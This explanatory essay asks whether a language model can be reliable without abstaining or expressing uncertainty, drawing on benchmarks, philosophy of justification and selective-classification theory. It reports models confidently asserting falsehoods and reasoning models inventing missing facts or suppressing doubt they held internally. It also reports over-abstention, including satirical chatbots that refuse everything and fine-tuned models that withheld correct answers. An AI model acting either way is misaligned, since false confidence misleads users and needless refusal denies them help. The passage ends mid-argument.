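# Can a system that never expresses uncertainty be reliable? Abstention and calibration as standards of reliability

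## A system that never answers, one that always does, and the terms for comparing them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text which words tend to follow which. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods in the same fluent, confident prose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A plausible falsehood presented as true, like each of these dates, is called a hallucination.

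Designers have two obvious ways to limit the damage. A system can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It can also state how confident it is in an answer, so that the reader knows how far to trust it. Several disciplines consider whether a system that does neither can still be reliable. Philosophers ask whether a good source of true beliefs must also recognise where it is weak, statisticians grade forecasters on whether their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and engineers want to know how often a device does its job.

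A system that has no confidence in anything and replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but nobody would want it. Kalai and colleagues call this the "degenerate model". It is a counterexample to the claim they want to prove, that models which learn from text must make errors. They exclude it because it fails at the basic task of a language model, which is to match the distribution of real text. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training assistants to avoid harm, had already noted that such an assistant would be harmless but "completely useless".

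Liberty's *Introducing the First Hallucination-Free LLM* (2024) is an April Fools' joke about a system that never answers. It announces Luna, a fictitious large language model whose makers have turned its confidence down to zero. Luna's hallucination rate drops to 0%, and so do its scores for coding, task completion and usefulness. Goody-2, a working chatbot that is also a satire, declines every request. BRAIN's *GOODY-2 is the world's most responsible AI model* advertises "a groundbreaking 0%" on standard benchmarks. According to a *WIRED* report quoted in Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots*, Goody-2 would not explain why the sky is blue because the answer might lead someone to stare at the sun.

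A system that never answers can come first or last among language models depending on the test, so tests don't settle how to judge it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions put to models without supporting evidence, and the right response to each is to decline. A system that never answers would get full marks on these questions. It would get zero on an ordinary test, which counts correct answers and gives nothing for a blank.

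### Four meanings of "zero confidence"

The phrase "no confidence in anything" is ambiguous. In the technical sense, confidence is the probability a system gives that its answer is correct. It may appear in words ("fairly sure"), as a number, or only in internal signals that an engineer can read. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, represents it as a function that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. Confidence in this sense is therefore undefined for a system that proposes no answer.

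A system that declines every question could therefore assign any probabilities to the possible answers. Low confidence is one reason to decline, but Wen and colleagues list others: the question may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know, or an answer may put somebody's safety or privacy at risk. Goody-2's refusals parody concerns about safety. Someone who sees only refusals can't tell whether the system has no information or has a great deal and has been instructed to release none of it.

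Giving every answer probability 0 is different from declining to answer. A system that replied "Canberra, probability 0" to a question about the capital of Australia would be claiming certainty that the capital is some other city. That claim is false, and it is as strong as a claim made with probability 1. On a yes-or-no question, probability 0 for "yes" is the same as probability 1 for "no". The system's probabilities would be correct only if all its answers were wrong, and a system that could pick the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question would have the information it needed to pick the right one. In the joke, Luna's designers set a confidence dial to zero and get "I don't know" as output. Getting that output requires an extra rule that lets the system answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold.

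A system can also express ignorance by spreading probability evenly over the options, giving 25% to each of four choices or 1/365 to each day on which a stranger might have been born. This sounds odd in conversation, as in an example from Kalai and colleagues: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." It also requires a list of options. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got three different invented answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Nobody has a complete list of what four letters might stand for, so it is unclear what an even spread would be.

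Finally, a system may have no degree of belief at all. A stone has none about the capital of Australia, and neither does a short script that prints "I don't know" whatever the user types. Philosophers disagree about how this state relates to suspending judgement, as an agnostic does. Friedman, in *Suspended judgment*, argues that suspension is, or at least involves, a genuine attitude, and on that view the stone and the script have not suspended judgement. A rival account reduces belief to credence (degree of belief) 1, disbelief to credence 0, and suspension to any precise credence in between. Friedman objects that in some cases a thinker must have credence 0 and may still suspend judgement. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that the objection confuses two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence. The two sides disagree about whether credence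 0 is compatible with suspended judgement, but neither takes them to be the same state, so "probability 0" and "no verdict" are distinct on either view.

### Terms for comparing systems

The literature uses "hallucination" and "abstention" in more than one sense. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a wider sense of hallucination that covers conflicts with facts about the world and with a text or instruction from the user. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum, on which a reply that declines to answer but then guesses is a partial abstention. Systems are easier to compare under a stricter definition, in which a system abstains only if it gives no answer, and a doubtful answer counts as an answer with low confidence. A silent system is one that abstains on every question.

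Two numbers describe the performance of a system that sometimes abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) models such a system as a pair of functions (f, g). For each question x, f produces an answer and g determines whether the system releases it (g(x) = 1) or holds it back (g(x) = 0). Coverage is then the average value of g, and a designer can accept lower coverage to reduce selective risk. If a system never answers, g is always 0, and its selective risk is undefined rather than 0% because the calculation divides by zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) accordingly defines selective risk only when the system answers at least one question.

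*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results for two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. On this test, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. These figures give coverage of 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and selective risk of about 76% and 54%. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

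*KGHaluBench* (2026) offers an even clearer comparison. Two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each correctly described 38.80% of the things the test asked about, but Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and Llama on 30.00%. By subtraction, Gemma abstained on under 3% of the questions and Llama on about 31%.

A model that makes fewer errors is not necessarily better at choosing when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns against comparing hallucination rates between models that answer different shares of the questions. A model with many errors might reach 99% accuracy if its operator released only the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident. A fair comparison must measure risk either at the same coverage for each model or across the whole range of coverage.

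A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Kalai and colleagues trace the strict form of this requirement to a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, where the forecasts concern rain. For every probability t, it should rain on a fraction t of the days for which the forecaster announced t. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a direct way to check a language model's calibration, which is to ask for its best guess and a confidence percentage, then plot the percentages against actual accuracy.

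Calibration is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. Kalai and colleagues use a minimal version of it in their proofs, and they observe that a program with no knowledge of the language could satisfy that version by giving every possible text the same probability. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the general point that calibration is a weak form of accuracy and that any coarsening of a distribution is calibrated. Coarsening means pooling unlike cases and giving them all their average. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

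That forecaster lacks resolution, the extent to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Resolution can fail in a way that is harder to catch when a model has learned an error from its sources. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. These wrong answers are not random guesses and may come with high confidence, in which case a rule that withholds only low-confidence answers would let them through.

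The last two terms are used to decide whether a system should answer, given its confidence. The confidence threshold, t, is the probability of being correct above which it should answer. The error penalty, L, is the number of points it loses for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the threshold, so L = t/(1 − t), the formula in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 0, and any answer with a chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining.

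### One hundred questions, four systems

In an invented example, four systems face the same 100 questions and have the same best guess available for each. The best guess is right on 90% of the 50 easy questions and 30% of the 50 hard ones. That gives 45 and 15 correct guesses, or 60 in all.

System A answers every question and never expresses uncertainty. System B never answers. System C answers every question and adds "60% sure" each time. System D reports 90% confidence on an easy question and 30% on a hard one, and it withholds its answer whenever its confidence is below 50%.

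| System | Output | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An answer to every question, no doubt voiced | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B | "I don't know" to every question | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | An answer to every question, always "60% sure" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| D | An answer at 90% confidence; no guess at 30% | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The systems all make the same guesses, so every difference in the table comes from what they release and how they label it. B's output doesn't show that 60 of its guesses were correct. C and D are both calibrated, C because 60 of its 100 answers are right and D because its guesses are right on 45 of the 50 easy questions and would have been right on 15 of the 50 hard ones. Only D has any resolution. A gives no confidence figure, so its calibration can't be checked unless a listener takes its flat assertions to mean 100%. Its 40 errors are hallucinations if they are plausible.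 C makes the same 40 errors with a warning attached, and whether the warning is enough to stop them from counting as hallucinations is debatable.

Among real models, o4-mini behaved much like A on SimpleQA, though it gave far fewer right answers. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini resembled D, but less closely. D separates easy questions from hard ones perfectly, while one cannot tell from OpenAI's counts whether gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

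Which of the four systems counts as reliable depends on which of five standards is used. On one view, a system is reliable if it is right often enough, even if it never expresses doubt. A stricter view requires that it never assert a falsehood. Engineers tend to add that it must also answer, because a device that never does its job is not reliable. Others hold that it is enough for a system's confidence to match its record. A view from decision theory holds that there is no single standard, because the right one depends on how much a wrong answer and a missing answer would each harm the person who asked.

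## The view that a system can be reliable without ever expressing doubt

A voltmeter never warns that a reading might be off, but electricians rely on it because the manufacturer has measured how far its readings stray and printed the figure in a data sheet. If the stated accuracy is 1%, a display of 12.0 volts means a true value between about 11.9 and 12.1. The user accounts for the uncertainty, and the device only has to stay within its stated error. A defender of System A, which answers all 100 questions without expressing doubt, can ask why a language model should have to do more. Its makers could publish its error rate and let it answer without hedging.

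The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this position its best-known support. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) distinguishes justified from unjustified beliefs by what causes them. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes this as "a high ratio of true to false beliefs". Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation mostly produce errors. Goldman does not say how high the ratio must be, only that it needn't be perfect.

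The theory does not require the believer to know the ratio. Goldman describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten that evidence. This person could not defend the belief if asked, yet it is still justified. Goldman also considers requiring a second belief about the reliability of the first, but objects that animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs. He is writing about belief, and whether a language model has beliefs is a separate question. But his test can also be applied to a model's answers by counting the true and false ones, regardless of whether the system comments on them.

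Sometimes a person also has to act at once, even if the system doesn't answer. An ambulance crew at an unmarked fork, for example, must go left or right. If a wrong turn would be equally bad in either direction, the crew should follow the system's best guess whether it has a 51% or a 99% chance of being right, so they are worse off if the system declines to give one.

There is also a commercial argument against expressing doubt. People who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, and if it often replies "I don't know", they may switch to a rival that always answers. OpenAI's proposal to stop rewarding guesses in tests could then lead to assistants that make fewer errors but lose users. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, partly agrees. She says in an IBM Think article on the proposal that a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would not be very useful. But she thinks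 current practice is at the opposite extreme, where developers put accuracy above everything else, and she wants tests that help them find a point in between.

The commercial argument also assumes that an assistant can express doubt only by refusing to answer. It can instead give its best guess and say that it is unsure, and how people respond to that is an empirical question. Either way, the risk of losing customers gives a company a reason to build System A, but it doesn't make A's answers more reliable.

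### What an average error rate leaves out

The voltmeter's data sheet works because its accuracy figure applies to every reading. If the meter has 1% accuracy, each reading is within 1% of the true voltage. System A's answers are each either right or plainly wrong, and its published error rate of 40% describes the whole batch. A user with one of those answers can't tell whether it is among the 50 that have a 10% chance of being wrong or the 50 that have a 70% chance.

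The figure also depends on how hard the users' questions are. If 90 of the 100 questions were easy, A would get 84 right and 16 wrong. If 90 were hard, it would get 36 right and 64 wrong. Although the system is the same in both cases, a data sheet compiled from one group of users would mislead the other group.

Goldman saw a version of this difficulty in his own theory. A process can be described broadly or narrowly, and its measured reliability depends partly on that choice. "Answering a question" succeeds 60% of the time in A, while "answering a hard question" succeeds 30% of the time, and a single answer may be an instance of both. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this "generality problem" among the three most important objections to the theory. Another is that if someone's clairvoyance happened to be reliable, most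 of us would still refuse to call some of the resulting beliefs justified. A published error rate partly answers the clairvoyance objection, since it gives the user evidence that the source works. It doesn't help with the generality problem, because the publisher still has to choose which class of questions to average over.

Goldman came to think a good ratio was not quite enough. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that period are inventions. The memories are accurate, and Jones goes on believing them, though he has excellent reason to trust his parents. Goldman judges the beliefs unjustified, because Jones has evidence that would have stopped him believing if he had used it properly. He therefore tentatively proposes that the believer must also not have had another reliable process available that would have prevented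 the belief. He means processes such as recalling evidence one already has, and he doesn't require a search for more.

Systems A and D make the same guesses, so this condition bears directly on the difference between them. If A's internal signals contain the same confidence figures as D's but its design doesn't use them, A's answers to the hard questions resemble Jones's memories, because something that would have held them back was available and went unused. If A has no such signals, the condition doesn't apply, and the only remaining objection is that A is often wrong. Goldman's theory therefore supports A only where A has no usable signals of doubt.

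### Doubt as a label and doubt as silence

If D released all its guesses, each labeled with its confidence, instead of withholding the doubtful half, its users would receive the same 60 correct guesses as A's users. Anyone who preferred A could ignore the labels. The labels would also let users with different needs treat the same output differently, as the table shows. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses L points, the error penalty.

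| Error penalty (L) | Score from using all 100 guesses | Score from using only the 50 at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 30 |

A's users can either accept every answer, as in the middle column, or stop using the system, and they do better to stop once L exceeds 1.5. With confidence labels, the system is worth using until L reaches 9, because users can choose to use only the confident half of its answers. Someone checking a contract would do that, while someone brainstorming for a pub quiz would use every guess.

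Labels can matter even when the decision is forced. For example, the ambulance crew's best guess might be left, but a wrong turn to the left would delay them by 60 minutes, because the road is too narrow to turn round in, while a wrong turn to the right would delay them by five. If p is the probability that left is correct, going left loses (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average and going right loses p × 5. Left is the better choice only if p is above about 92%. If p is 80% and the system gives only the answer "left", a crew that follows it will take the turn that loses more time on average.

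Withholding guesses does lose some correct answers. D as originally described suppresses 15 correct guesses along with 35 wrong ones, and real systems can lose far more correct answers for less benefit. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they started from, on 1,000 questions. In the two Trust-Align models, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose to almost 90%, from 35.7% in the smaller model and 57.0% in the larger. But they attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and the share of all answerable questions that they got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7% and from 57.9% to 24.5%. On the answerable questions they did attempt, they were about as accurate as before. The models abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but among the answerable ones they withheld right and wrong answers almost indiscriminately.

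A better-designed reward can work much better. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems, each with an instruction that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. One model learned all five levels of caution, so a user can choose among them. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model was still far from dependable when it did answer. Its success rate can't have been above 17.8%, so at least a third of its answers were wrong. The simpler method it replaced could fail badly. In a maze task, standard training with a moderate reward for retreating to safety soon produced a system that only retreated.

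In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the 2025 model o4-mini answered almost every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half. o4-mini's share of questions answered was 51 percentage points higher, but its share of correct answers was only 2 points higher and its share of errors was 49 points higher. It scores better overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2/49, or about 4%, of the credit for a right one. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison to illustrate how scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. Because the two models also differ in what they know, the figures don't isolate the effect of abstaining as the comparison of A and D does. They still make it hard to argue that o4-mini's readiness to answer helped people who needed facts.

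### Questions that have no answer

A pocket calculator displays an error message when a user divides by zero, and many digital voltmeters show an overload sign when the voltage exceeds their range. Even instruments that seem never to express doubt therefore show an error instead of a result when an input is outside what they can handle, and a system that always answers has no equivalent.

Language models are often asked questions that can't be answered. Kalai and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can reach 100% accuracy in real use, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on unavailable information. If 10% of questions have no answer, a system that always gives one is wrong at least 10% of the time.

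Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, the broadest test of how models handle these cases. It combines 20 datasets, chosen from 82 candidates, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or call for a personal opinion. Others concern facts that may have changed since the model's training, leave out a necessary detail, or don't make clear what the person wants. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from standard problems.

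A model counts as abstaining on an unanswerable question if it declines to answer, asks for clarification or adds a suitable caveat. This definition is broader than giving no answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model expresses doubt in any form. Another language model marked the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

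Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical ones. Model size made almost no difference to the average among versions of Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were worse even in mathematics, the subject in which reasoning training helps most. When a word problem was missing facts, the models often invented some and solved the resulting problem.

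The models' written reasoning often contained expressions of uncertainty that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. These are nearly real-world cases of Goldman's Jones, because evidence against answering was available and the models still answered with flat assertions. Publishing an error rate would not fix this, because the system would still be discarding information it had about the particular question.

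Newer work supports the finding that reasoning weakens abstention, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and gave some of the questions to people. Every reasoning model was worse than the people at recognising when to abstain, and the gap between answering and abstaining was wider than in the models' ordinary counterparts. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which pairs images with instructions for a robot, raising the reasoning effort of the GPT 5.4 models lowered their rate of abstention. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) finds an average decline of only 2.6% when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, but a prompt changes a model much less than retraining does.

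The weakness seems to come from what developers reward, and changing the reward reduces it. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after a model had settled whether information was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average while preserving the models' ability to answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, rewarded abstention more when more of a model's own attempts at a question failed. On questions with no known answer, their 8-billion-parameter model beat three much larger proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on a score that balances missed abstentions against needless ones. That result comes from a single training run.

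Leading models now differ in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer among the choices, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%, so one company's models included one that behaved almost like System A and another that was very cautious. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

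Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is on the list. That is harsh on a model that can't identify the answer, since the findings are obscure and declining may be sensible. Removing the correct option will also make little difference to such a model. This doesn't excuse the Sol model, which almost always picked an option even when none was correct.

### Where the view holds

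A confidence label is useful only if it would change what somebody does. Suppose a system's most demanding user acts on an answer only when its probability of being correct is at least t. If the system's accuracy is above t on every kind of question that a confidence signal could distinguish, that user would act on every answer with or without the signal, and so would everyone less demanding. In that case, expressing doubt would not make the system more useful.

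High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that every answer is reliable enough for the user. Imagine a system that is always right on 98% of questions and right half the time on the other 2%. It is 99% accurate overall, but a user who needs 90% accuracy would still want to know which answers belong to the 2%. System A's answers are all reliable enough only for users whose threshold is below 30%, its accuracy on hard questions.

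The view also holds in a narrow domain with a published error rate, as long as every question has an answer and the questions in use resemble those in the test. A program that sorts incoming letters into five departments could meet these conditions, since each letter belongs to one of the departments and last year's letters are a fair guide to this year's. If the firm knows that the program misroutes 3% of letters, it can decide whether that is tolerable and employ someone to redirect them. The firm then allows for the program's errors, as the electrician does for the voltmeter's.

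A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary. People ask it about homework, dogs' medicines and Arctic fieldwork. Some of their questions have no answer, and a wrong answer would harm some people much more than others. The 75% error rate of o4-mini on SimpleQA's short factual questions is a poor guide to how often it would be wrong on these questions.

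## The view that reliability means never asserting a falsehood

System A gave 40 wrong answers to 100 questions, and it could have avoided all of them by saying nothing. An old tradition in philosophy recommends something close to that, holding that a careful thinker affirms only what is safe from error. Applied to a source of information, this means the source is reliable if everything it asserts is true, however little it asserts.

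### Withholding assent

The ancient Greek sceptics carried the idea furthest. Sextus Empiricus, whose books are the main surviving account of their school, describes suspension of judgement as a standstill of the intellect in which a person neither affirms nor denies anything. The sceptics had stock phrases for this state, such as "I determine nothing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, its reward was tranquillity, so accuracy was not the main attraction. But someone who suspends judgement on every question also makes no errors, just as a silent system makes none.

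René Descartes wanted to avoid error and still gain knowledge. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he argues that people make mistakes only when they judge. A person who imagines a chimera has made no mistake, because it is true that they are imagining it. They make one if they judge that something outside the mind resembles it. According to the Fourth Meditation, the understanding presents ideas and the will assents to them, but the will, in the translation on SparkNotes, is "of much wider range than the understanding". People can therefore assent to things they don't understand, and then they easily go wrong. Descartes's remedy is to withhold assent from whatever one does not perceive clearly and distinctly.

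In the (f, g) model of a system that sometimes abstains, f produces an answer and g determines whether the system gives it. The understanding would be f, and the will would be g. However often f is wrong, the system makes no errors as long as g withholds every wrong answer.

The remedy works only if clear and distinct perceptions are always true. Descartes adopts that as a general rule in the Third Meditation, but he worries that a powerful enough God could deceive him even about two plus three making five. He concludes that he can't be certain of anything else until he finds out whether God exists and could be a deceiver. If his proof of a God who does not deceive fails, a thinker could follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong.

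The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that caution is a moral duty. His example is a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford holds him guilty when it sinks, and says he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. By the same reasoning, it is not enough for a system to have asserted nothing false, since it could guess ten times and be right each time by luck. William James later objected that a person can also fail by missing truths. Someone who sides with Clifford needs a system whose evidence rules out error, and computer scientists have worked out when a program can have such evidence.

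### Programs that answer only when they cannot be wrong

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, study a learner that is given labelled examples of a concept, such as who counts as a dependent for US income tax. From these it produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about any new case. They call the learner reliable if the program answers "Yes" only when the true answer is yes and "No" only when it is no.

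This definition doesn't limit how often a system can say "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan point out that a learner could satisfy it without looking at any examples, by producing a program that says "I don't know" every time. They call that answer useless and make usefulness a separate requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must say "I don't know" in no more than a fraction ε of cases, where the user chooses δ and ε. The program may fail to be useful if the training examples happen to be unrepresentative, but it must be reliable even then.

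A program can meet the stricter demand by keeping a list of every rule that fits what it has seen and answering only when all of them agree. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, illustrate the method with a bar. One of the regulars is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he or she is there, and another is a peacemaker, whose presence prevents it. The program must predict whether a given group will fight, without being told who has which role. With three regulars, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six ways to assign the roles. Three evenings might go like this:

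| Group in the bar | Assignments still possible | What they predict | Program's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 6 | Two predict a fight, four don't | "I don't know" | A fight |
| Ann and Cal | 2 | Neither predicts a fight | "No fight" | No fight |
| Ann alone | 2 | One predicts a fight, one doesn't | "I don't know" | A fight |

The first fight shows that Cal, the only one absent, is the peacemaker. On the second evening the program can give an answer that is certain to be right, even though either Ann or Ben could still be the instigator. After the third evening only one assignment is left, and the program never has to output "I don't know" again. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one assignment, so the program gives that answer fewer times than there are assignments. With ten regulars there are 90 assignments, so it outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. A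 program that only memorised outcomes might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

For a complicated concept, the list of possible rules would be too long to handle. Rivest and Sloan therefore have a teacher break the concept into simple steps and teach them in order. In their simplified version of the tax rule, one of the seven steps is deciding whether the person is the taxpayer's child or parent. The learner keeps a short list of candidate rules for each step and ignores any example on which the candidates for an earlier step disagree. The finished program may still receive a case that its lists don't settle, such as the taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter when every generation between them has died. It then outputs "I don't know" instead of misclassifying her.

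### How much silence the guarantee costs

A silent system passes Rivest and Sloan's test for reliability but fails Li and colleagues' definition of a program that "knows what it knows". In their definition, an opponent picks the true rule from a known set and also picks every question. Every answer the program gives must be within a margin ε of the truth, and a single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The chance of a failed run must be at most δ. The program may also reply "I don't know", after which it sees the outcome, but the number of these replies must stay below a limit fixed in advance. A silent system exceeds any such limit if the questions continue long enough.

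The program is allowed a small chance of failure because observations can be noisy. Suppose it has to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. No number of tosses determines this exactly, but by Li and colleagues' formula, the program needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses to be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. To be within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, it must say "I don't know" 738 times before giving its estimate.

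Recognizing what it doesn't know also helps a program learn. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who repeatedly chooses among three routes with unknown costs. After trying the middle route, which costs 13, the traveller might fit a plausible formula to the costs seen so far and estimate 14 for each of the others. Because of this unsupported guess, the traveller would take the middle route forever and never discover that the top one costs only 12. A more careful traveller would notice that the data don't determine the top route's cost, try that route and find that it is cheaper.

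Many programs get no feedback once they are in use. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse what such a program can guarantee after training on m examples. They call it perfect learning when the program's selective risk is certain to be zero. A program can achieve this trivially by rejecting every question, so they ask how many questions it can answer without losing the guarantee. The best strategy is again to answer exactly where all the surviving rules agree, because anywhere else at least one of them would contradict the program's answer, and that rule might be the true one.

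If the number of possible rules |F| is finite and no larger than the number of possible cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (1/m)(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

In the bar with ten regulars, |F| is 90. If the groups come at random from a fixed distribution, then with 95% probability the program can answer for at least 35% of groups after 100 evenings and at least 93% after 1,000, without ever being wrong.

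System D, by contrast, answers when its confidence is above 50%. Five of its 50 answers are wrong, and a higher threshold wouldn't help, because D is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the usual method, setting a threshold on a confidence score, does not give the best selection rule for perfect learning. The best selection rule does not depend on degrees of confidence, since it blocks an answer if even one surviving rule disagrees.

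A program that must never assert a falsehood may have to leave an enormous number of questions unanswered. Suppose a program must learn a rule that requires every condition in a certain set to hold, and 40 conditions might belong to the set. A program that is allowed to guess can say "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most 41 mistakes before it learns the rule. Li and colleagues show that a program that is not allowed to guess can need a number of "I don't know" replies that grows like 2 to the power n/2, where n is the number of conditions. For 40 conditions, that is on the order of a million. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) treats the two programs as the ends of a range that also includes learners that make some mistakes and leave some questions unanswered.

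When there are infinitely many possible rules, a system guaranteed to make no errors may be unable to answer anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider rules that separate two kinds of case with a straight line. They construct a distribution in which the cases are spread along two facing arcs. For any finite set of examples from it, some lines that fit the examples disagree about practically every new case, so coverage is zero. No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more, so a system can be certain of making no errors only if it, in effect, never answers. With other distributions, coverage can be higher. If the cases come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, for example, the system can achieve useful coverage given enough examples.

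### What the guarantee assumes

Unlike System A's error rate, Rivest and Sloan's guarantee doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. If the questions came from a different population, their program might say "I don't know" more often, but all its answers would still be correct.

However, this holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose the bar has no instigator or peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever Ann and Ben are both there. When they fight on the first evening, the program wrongly infers that Cal is the peacemaker. If all three come the next evening, both remaining assignments predict peace, so the program answers "No fight", which is wrong. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, the error would go uncorrected, because the program receives outcomes only after answering "I don't know". They acknowledge this limitation. If the true rule is outside the set, they still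 require a limit on the number of "I don't know" replies, but they no longer require the other answers to be accurate.

The assumption that the true rule is among the candidates plays the same role as Descartes's premise that clear and distinct perceptions are true. Each method eliminates error only if its assumption is correct, and applying the method carefully doesn't show that it is. Adding more candidate rules makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also makes disagreement among them more likely, so the program may answer less often.

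The examples must also be free of errors. If someone records a fight that didn't happen, the program may cross the true assignment off its list. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that some candidate rule is perfect. It shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, a program that may abstain can match the performance of the best rule in its set. But if that rule makes errors, matching it doesn't guarantee true answers.

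The theorems give no guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can write down a set of rules sure to contain the truth about everything people might ask, and because the text it learns from contains mistakes. They do show that in a small, well-understood domain, a program can learn from examples, answer most questions and never be wrong.

### The argument for the silent system

If a system must never assert a falsehood, and nobody can guarantee that for its answers, silence looks like the safe choice. The argument runs as follows:

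1. A system hallucinates only if it asserts a plausible falsehood as if it were true.
2. A silent system replies "I don't know" to every question and asserts nothing else.
3. Someone who replies "I don't know" does not assert a falsehood.
4. Therefore, a silent system never hallucinates.

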